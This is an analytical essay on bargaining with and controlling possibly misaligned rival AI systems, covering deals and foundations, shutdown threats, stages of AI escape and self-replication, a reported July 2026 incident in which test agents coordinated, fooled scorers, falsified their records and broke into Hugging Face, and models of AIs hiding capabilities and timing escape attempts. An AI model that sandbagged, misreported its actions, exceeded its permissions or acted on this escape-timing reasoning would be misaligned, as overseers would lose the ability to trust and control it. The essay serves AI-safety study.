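The simplest remedy is to finish the exchange quickly. For example, A reveals one security hole, and people confirm that it is real and give A the agreed computing time the same afternoon. If A would have to give up 3 points in an exchange, it could split the exchange into ten equal parts and risk only 0.3 points at a time. A would also learn something about people each time they kept their word. Redwood Research favours rewarding an AI immediately when it can immediately show better behaviour, partly because this builds a record for later deals.

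Quick deals are better suited to help that people can verify within hours or days, such as a security hole, a demonstration that A has been hiding its abilities, or some research. A's promise never to seize power is the hardest to verify, because A can keep it for years while waiting for a better chance. Paying A can also be a problem, because computing time that it can use as it likes might help it prepare to act against people, and money that it cannot spend may be worth little to it.

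An outside guarantor can hold the payment when a deal takes longer. AIs are not legal persons and cannot sue over a broken contract, so Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests without doing anything illegal or dangerous to people. The company would donate money marked for a particular AI, and the foundation would invest most of it until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. By then they might have better tools for reading the AI's motives. A would still have to trust the trustees, but they would be chosen for their commitment to the task and would have no competing business to protect.

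A foundation is better at guaranteeing money than survival, though a court might decide that an AI has no claim on the fund. The foundation cannot prevent a government from ordering B's shutdown. It could protect B from deletion by keeping a copy of the weights, but that would add another copy that B's operator could not reach. If the foundation could also run the copy, the operator would lose part of its own leverage. It would be safer for the foundation to store an encrypted copy while someone else held the key.

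A public record of honesty could support every other arrangement. A company could state when it will and will not deceive its models, let outsiders check that it follows these rules, and publish the deals it has honoured. This record would enter the training data of later models and become harder to fake as more independent people wrote about it. But developers also test models in staged situations, and they cannot always disclose these tests, because a model that always knew it was being tested could behave well only then. A company might therefore reserve one channel for statements it guarantees to be true and leave its ordinary tests outside the guarantee, though a single false statement through that channel could destroy trust in it.

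Researchers can build credibility with AIs now with few resources, but the process is slow. Redwood Research lists broken promises in a tense period with several competing developers among the things that could damage human credibility. The rival AIs A and B would exist in such a period, and one company's broken promise might make every other company harder to believe.

Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of its publicly released models is the clearest existing assurance about one of these powers. Keeping it costs the company little, doesn't require anyone to know what a model wants, and allows mistakes to be corrected. If investigators later found that B had kept its side of a deal, they could still reward it, including in ways that depend on running it again, which would be impossible if it had been deleted.

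But for an AI like B, the commitment removes only part of the danger. In the earlier example, having its weights kept was worth only 2 points to B in a shutdown, because a stored model cannot pursue its goals any more than a deleted one can. The promise would matter more to an AI that could wait, and an operator could make the promise more valuable by agreeing to run the model from time to time. The commitment also lasts only as long as the company does, and it covers released models, so a misaligned AI that never left the company's own machines would need a separate promise.

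A promise to keep the weights also weakens the threat of a shutdown. If B believed the promise, B would expect to lose 17 points from a shutdown instead of 19. This reduction seems small compared with the benefit of a rule that reassures many models at once, and people could still use a shutdown or a cut in compute as a penalty.

### Would bargaining reward misalignment?

If people pay AIs that admit to being misaligned and give aligned ones nothing, they appear to reward misalignment. The danger is limited because a payment into a foundation does not change a model's weights as a reward in training does, but it can still affect later models that learn about the payments. Some might claim to be misaligned just to collect the money, and Redwood Research expects that some models would offer deals for no particular reason. It suggests paying only if the AI was really scheming and can help. Another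 option is to pay for useful acts, such as reporting a security hole, and to pay aligned models the same amount for them as misaligned ones.

The size of the payment can create a bad incentive too. If people compensate each AI for whatever it gives up by helping, a ruthless AI that might have seized power would earn far more than one that would never have harmed anyone, which gives up almost nothing. An AI that expected this might even try to make its own goals more aggressive, though people could refuse to pay any AI they later found had done so.

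Blackmail is a more direct problem. If people pay A for every security hole it reports, A can create holes in the software it writes and then collect payment for reporting them. People could refuse to pay for removing any danger that A had caused, but that would rule out paying A to end secret sabotage, which is on Redwood Research's list of things to buy. If an offer covered only sabotage begun before its announcement, A would have no reason to begin more in the hope of payment. People would also have to refuse later deals of the same kind, which could be difficult if the new sabotage was doing serious damage.

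One view is that people should never choose an action because an AI would dislike it, since this invites AIs to treat people the same way. Under this rule, an operator could still restrict B because it was dangerous, or retrain it to correct its behaviour, but could not threaten to retrain it just because B would lose the most from that. People would give up some leverage, but their assurances might become more believable, because B could predict their actions from the danger it posed instead of guessing which concession they wanted next.

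Good detection can achieve some of what a threat would. Suppose B hides its goals, and its company has a 30 per cent chance of discovering them and then retraining B successfully. Hiding leaves B with an average chance of success of about 14 per cent, so an offer in return for a confession has to be worth more than 14 points. If the chance of discovery rises to 60 per cent, an offer worth a little over 8 points is enough. But the smaller offer works only if B is assured of its reward after it confesses, because B will stay silent if it expects the confession to lead straight to retraining. For an early AI with only a 1 per cent chance of success, an offer worth less than one point would be enough even with a 30 per cent chance of discovery.

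## How the powers lapse as AI systems gain their own infrastructure

The threats and promises discussed so far assume that B's company can reach every copy of B that matters. People would probably lose that control in stages, and each resource B gained would weaken a different human power. For example, B might have a copy of its weights stored somewhere but no machine to run it on, or a rented machine but no money for next month's rent.

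### What B gains at each stage

| What B acquires | What people can no longer count on | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of its weights elsewhere | That deletion and retraining are final | Stop every running copy |
| Computers outside its operator's control | Restriction, cuts in compute, complete shutdown | Find the machines and get their owners to switch them off |
| A steady income | That the outside copies will run out of money | Close accounts, warn customers and hosts |
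| The ability to train successors | That B will become obsolete | Limit access to large clusters of chips |
| Chips, power and repairs without human help | That B needs people at all | Attack the equipment |

Suppose B has stored a copy of its weights on a server its company doesn't know about, and there is a one-in-four chance that somebody eventually runs them. In the running example, deletion is then no worse for B than a shutdown with the weights kept. B would give up 17 points to avoid deletion, down from 19, and A would give up 5 points to have B deleted, down from 6. Retraining is no longer final either, because B's original goal survives in the stored copy. These changes have reduced people's leverage very little so far.

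These powers lose much more of their leverage once B can run copies outside its company. If B controls enough machines to keep a 10 per cent chance of success even after the company deletes everything else, deletion lowers its chance by 10 percentage points, about half as much as before. The company also can't restrict the outside copies or reduce their compute. Even a few outside copies can matter, because they can pursue B's goal all day, while the company's copies mostly answer customers under supervision. If the company runs 10,000 copies and 50 run outside, a shutdown removes 99.5 per cent of B's output but leaves those 50 free to keep working on B's goal.

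An AI can keep rented machines only while it can pay for them. Suppose one copy of B needs eight chips at $3 an hour each, for a total of $24 an hour. With $100,000 in stolen funds, it could run for about 174 days. If it also earned $20 an hour from online work, the money would last almost three years, and if it earned more than $24 an hour, it could run indefinitely and save for a second copy. These prices are invented, but the arithmetic suggests that people could act against a copy they can't find by pushing its earnings below its costs. Banks could close the accounts it uses, and cloud hosts could demand proof of identity from new customers.

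An escaped B would also fall behind. Its former company would keep training better models, and within a year or two B might face much more capable systems, including A's successors. To keep up, B would have to train its own successor and pass its goals on to it. Training takes far more chips than running a few copies, and a large cluster of chips is easier for others to find.

The last stage is probably the slowest, because B would need robots and factories to replace the people who make chips, generate power and repair machines. Until then, an escaped copy depends on human labour, even if the workers don't know whom they are working for. A newly escaped copy also has only a fraction of the chips that B had in service, must hide from hosts, banks and investigators while it works, and can't go to court if a supplier cheats it.

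B may go through the stages in a different order. An agent with a payment account may have an income before it has a computer of its own. An AI that does much of its company's research might influence its successor before any copy of it escapes.

### How close current systems are

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides independent replication into separate abilities, including obtaining the model's weights, deploying a copy on new machines, and obtaining money or compute. These roughly match the first three rows of the table. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

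UK AISI tests the abilities one at a time in closed environments, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers where possible. If a model can't do all of the tasks, it probably can't replicate on its own. But the institute does not claim that a model which passes every test could replicate in practice. If replication took four steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four would be only 13 per cent. At 90 per cent per step it would be 66 per cent, so moderate improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance of replication.

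According to Transformer, UK AISI considers models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they have trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It also has no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. That would place the main obstacle between the first stage and the second. However, its results for the leading models date from the third quarter of 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since. A low success rate is also less reassuring for a system that runs in thousands of copies. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and nobody noticed the failures, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeded.

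A misaligned AI may not have to leave its company. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the potential for AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission and outside its controls. METR's central finding, as summarised in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. Such a deployment would probably not have survived an active investigation or a shutdown, according to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*.

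The motive in METR's analysis is to finish assigned work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to pursue assigned problems aggressively, and that METR's hardest tasks routinely led agents to cheat. An agent might therefore take extra computing time just to complete a task. B would have a stronger reason, since more compute would serve its long-term goal.

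According to BestHub, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its agent traffic escaped its automated monitors, and Anthropic's monitoring caught more than 80 per cent of artificial attacks. Anthropic's figure looks optimistic compared with its other test, described earlier, in which monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks every time. OpenAI's figure would still leave room for a small deployment at a large company. If agents carried out a million tasks a day, 0.1 per cent would be a thousand tasks.

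A hidden deployment inside the company would need no outside machines or income, because it would run on machines the company already pays for. Anyone who could switch off the data centre could still stop it. B's company could no longer be sure of removing B while leaving everything else running, but it could stop all the work on the affected machines. That would disrupt more work than an ordinary shutdown, so a threat to do it would be harder to believe.

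### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents getting outside their operator's limits. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both describe it. OpenAI was testing two models on hacking tasks, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

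About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

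| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other notes during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared store | Responders traced an alert to the tests; on-call staff saw no need to stop them |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, closed the known routes and resumed cyber tests |
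| 8–9 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI got in touch as a customer |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security tool raised an alert |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |

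OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. An alert about separate activity on OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery. If the agents had been quiet after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer, though Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Some of its staff knew about the agents' messages in May and June, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant.

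Even if the threat is to stop B "as soon as" it breaks a rule, B's company can act only as fast as its internal communication allows. It could have the evidence on file and still take weeks to respond.

OpenAI also had trouble keeping track of its own copies. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked away the weights. On 29 July the company found and stopped another version from the same family. Staff most likely missed it because few people were using it. If A had given something in exchange for a complete shutdown on 23 July, it would have waited six days to get one.

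On 19 July, after the first wave of activity, agents running on another internal model, which OpenAI had trained differently, found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used them to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

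The agents could run programs on Hugging Face's servers, but they had not escaped as the table defines it, because the models directing those programs ran at OpenAI. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR could not establish why the runs ended. If OpenAI had known about the attack, it could have stopped it with an ordinary shutdown.

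The agents also did not behave like B. METR found many of them willing to ruin their own tasks to get information for the others, and none of the aims it describes involved keeping a model in existence. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that such behaviour depends heavily on the setting. With the instructions and software of its commercial coding product, the tendency to break into other systems fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. This is good news about ordinary products but weaker evidence about B, because B's goals would not come from a badly designed test.

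The agents' interest in altering their own records may matter more for bargaining. In about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, an agent made the record show one action while it carried out another. All the cases METR saw were small tests meant for the automatic scorer, not human readers, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. An operator who uses these records to judge whether B kept an agreement would need a second source, such as network traffic or power use.

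Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a stronger conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026). Cotra writes that another jump of this size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company, and that frontier agents would probably be able to set one up within six months. Cotra describes agents bringing newer models into the group, weakening the company's monitoring, and gradually taking over the work of developing AI. B could then influence its successors without paying for a computer. Cotra presents this as a personal view and extrapolates from a single incident, but the scenario doesn't depend on getting and keeping outside computers, the skill that AISI found weakest.

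### When only one of the two has escaped

A and B might escape at different times. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance every month of getting a working copy onto machines its operator can't reach, independently of the other, and that nobody recovers such a copy. After a year, each has about a 54 per cent chance (0.95 to the twelfth power) of still being contained.

| Time | Both contained | Exactly one escaped | Both escaped |
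|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 6 months | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| 12 months | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| 24 months | 9% | 41% | 50% |

From about the eighth month until the twenty-first, the most likely situation is that one AI has escaped and the other has not, so people would have full control over only one of them.

This changes what people can offer and to which AI. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100 and A wins it 60 per cent of the time if people stay neutral. Suppose A is still contained and people have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, but B has escaped and their chance of stopping B has fallen to 30 per cent.

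| | Gain if people act against its rival | Loss if people act against it |
|---|---|---|
| A, contained | 12 | 54 |
| B, escaped | 54 | 12 |

People can now threaten A severely but offer it little, while they can offer B a lot but threaten it only weakly. They could still extract a lot from either. But if A foresees that escaping would bring it better offers and weaker threats, it has another reason to escape. People could weaken that reason by announcing in advance that they will never act against a contained AI on behalf of an escaped one. They would give up the 54 they could offer B, and A would no longer need to fear that they would act against it for B.

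While both AIs are contained, only people can protect A from deletion by its own company. If B escapes and has spare machines, it could also offer to store A's weights, or even to run them. A might well refuse, because it would have to trust a rival with its only safe copy.

The assumption that the escapes are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. If A and B run on the same host's machines, one security flaw might release both. If they always escape together, there is a 54 per cent chance that both are still contained after a year and a 46 per cent chance that both are free, and there is never a period when only one is free. By contrast, if people notice the first escape at once and cut the other AI's monthly chance of escaping from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance that exactly one has escaped after a year rises to 65 per cent, and the chance that both have falls to 6 per cent. Better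 security after a first escape therefore makes one-sided leverage more likely, though that is clearly preferable to losing control of both AIs.

### Getting an escaped AI back under control

In the model above, escape is permanent, which may be too pessimistic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. For the costly ones, it proposes containing the AI by cutting off what it needs to operate, then removing it completely before anyone lifts the restrictions. The paper groups these measures into three classes by severity, and the last column of the table applies them to the two rivals.

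| Class | Measures against a hostile AI | Could people spare A while they act against B? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, at most closing one data centre | Usually |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network, disabling robots | Only if A runs elsewhere |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Hardly |

As B spreads, the measures that still work against it become less selective. A government that switches off the power in a region stops B there, but probably A as well, so it can't offer A the blackout as a favour. So people may lose the ability to take sides well before they lose the ability to stop both AIs.

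The harm from using these powers also rises steeply. Gruetzemacher expects the most severe measures to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve them for cases where people are about to lose control of their future, and only after very reliable confirmation. B could reasonably doubt a threat to cut the power for any lesser reason. Stocks of food and medicine and backup power for hospitals would make the threat more believable by reducing the harm of carrying it out. Partly for this reason, Gruetzemacher recommends investing in them now, which he notes would be politically easier than slowing AI development.

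Gruetzemacher also describes a short period after an escape when a capable AI is independent but has not yet spread, and still relies on machines that people can identify. A targeted response has the best chance of working during this period. The July incident shows how easily people could miss it. If B's outside copies doubled every three days, one copy would become eight in the nine days between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery of it. Gruetzemacher's framework largely leaves out detection and verification, but detection was the slow part in July, since OpenAI began containment the same day it learned of the attack.

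Removing the AI afterwards may be harder than containing it. B could leave dormant copies on many devices that start again when people restore the network. If people lift the restrictions before finding those copies, they may have to contain the AI again. The surest remedy is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would accept this unless the damage had already been close to existential.

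Gruetzemacher reviews three options against a rogue AI that Michael Vermeer of RAND put forward in 2025: shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and sending other AI systems after it. Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult, though a partial one would still disrupt an AI that relies on the internet. The pulse would destroy much of what people need along with what the AI needs.

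The third option comes in two forms. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue system and eliminate them. "Digital vermin" would spread quickly through computer systems and compete with the rogue for resources, though Vermeer is unsure whether they could do so effectively. Gruetzemacher thinks these tools would be more useful for removing an AI that people had already contained, since the tools can't immediately cut an AI off from power or networks. He also notes that a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting.

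This last point is a serious problem if A is the hunter. A would be an obvious candidate because it is capable, may know a good deal about B, and gains from B's removal. But to hunt B, A needs network access and the freedom to act without approval, and it needs the same things to escape. Suppose B is free, and A has a 60 per cent chance of eliminating it and an independent 20 per cent chance of copying itself somewhere during the hunt.

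| Result of the hunt | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither AI is free | 48% |
| Only B is free | 32% |
| Only A is free | 12% |
| Both are free | 8% |

Without the hunt, B would certainly still be free, so given these figures people would probably accept the risk. But the figures make A look better than it is. A stays free only while the hunt lasts, so it has a reason to leave a few copies of B to hunt later. It could also report a success that people cannot check. A narrower system, trained only to recognise B's activity and report it to people, would be less effective but need far fewer permissions.

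### Bargaining while the window closes

If people expect to lose their powers over B, they may decide to use them early. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have explained some wars this way. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it has the strength to demand better ones, so its declining neighbour may prefer to fight now. Mohseni notes that Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the analysis of AI rights described earlier, considers such commitment problems and bargaining failures caused by hidden information unusually likely between people and AIs.

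Mohseni turns the argument into a model with two periods. In the first, people and an AI reach an agreement. People can then halt the development of more capable, independent AI and keep that agreement, or let development continue and bargain again when the AI is stronger. They halt if they expect the second agreement to give them less than the first. An invented example shows why halting can be wasteful. Suppose the first agreement gives people 40 units and the AI 60. Continued development would raise the total to 300, but the AI would be strong enough to leave people with only 30, so people halt. Both sides would have gained if development had continued and the AI had given people 60 and kept 240.

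The AI would gladly promise them the 60 beforehand, but their decision depends on whether they can believe it. If they would get 30 after a broken promise, they should let development continue only if they think the AI is more than one-third likely to keep its word. If they would get nothing, they should think it more than two-thirds likely. Mohseni shows that when the AI can bind itself to the later terms, people halt development only when halting is not a waste. A sufficiently aligned AI would not need to bind itself. Any other AI would need a binding device that holds even though the AI may later outthink whoever enforces it, so people would do best to set the device up while they can still halt development.

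With two rivals, halting is both more tempting and harder. A wants B stopped early because an escaped B would be much harder to remove. If A would give up 6 points for B's deletion today but only 3 once B has a copy outside, a 5 per cent monthly chance of escape reduces the deletion's expected value to A to about 4.6 points after a year. A should therefore be willing to make concessions for an early shutdown, and people have a reason to make that trade soon. But if people stop only B, they still have the same problem with A. Stopping the growth of both avoids this, but two companies, and perhaps two governments, would have to give up the 300 units at the same time.

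To halt at the right moment, people also need to know how capable the AIs are. Suppose they have made it known that they will halt any AI they find to be highly capable. Such an AI then does better to perform poorly in tests on purpose, unless doing so costs it too much. In Mohseni's model it hides its ability if

cost of hiding < (1 − η) × V,

where η (eta) is the chance that testers see through the deception and V is what the AI expects to gain by being allowed to continue. If V is 10 and testers have a 40 per cent chance of noticing, the AI hides as long as this costs it less than 6. Mohseni assumes that the AI's capability is unrelated to its alignment and that highly capable AIs are not too common. Under these conditions, all highly capable AIs hide their ability in every equilibrium of the kind he examines, including the aligned ones that value continuing. An AI that people catch hiding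 its ability is therefore not necessarily misaligned.

A rival might help here. If A can recognise B's real ability from its work or from their contacts, and this raises the chance of detection from 40 to 80 per cent, B gains from hiding that ability only if it loses less than 2 by doing so. People would need evidence they could test for themselves, as with any report by one rival on the other. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone, and tracking how far AI systems still depend on people. For B, that would mean finding out where its copies run, who pays for them and what would stop working if people withdrew. Some of this can be seen in contracts and electricity bills, and B can't hide it simply by doing badly in a test.

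B must also decide when to act. Suppose it would have a 10 per cent chance of success if it tried to escape today and 30 per cent if it waited a year, but there is an even chance that its company retires or retrains it in the meantime. Its overall chance of success if it waits is 15 per cent, so B waits. If there is also a 40 per cent chance that A escapes first and leaves B with nothing to win, that figure falls to 9 per cent, and the rivalry gives B a reason to act today. Gruetzemacher similarly warns that a system which expects a replacement soon may take large risks.

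An assurance can reverse this. If the company convinces B that the chance of retirement or retraining within the year is only 20 per cent, waiting is worth 14.4 per cent, and B waits again. But B is waiting for a better opportunity, so the assurance gives people a year and no guarantee beyond that. They would naturally use the year to improve security. Suppose they announce a programme that will cut B's chance of escaping a year from now from 30 to 15 per cent. Waiting is then worth only 7.2 per cent, and B is again better off acting at once. Like Fearon's declining state, B now has a reason to act before its position weakens. To avoid provoking an immediate escape attempt, people would have to make one harder before they announce the rest of the programme. If they first cut today's chance from 10 to 5 per cent, B does better to wait even when it knows about the later improvements.
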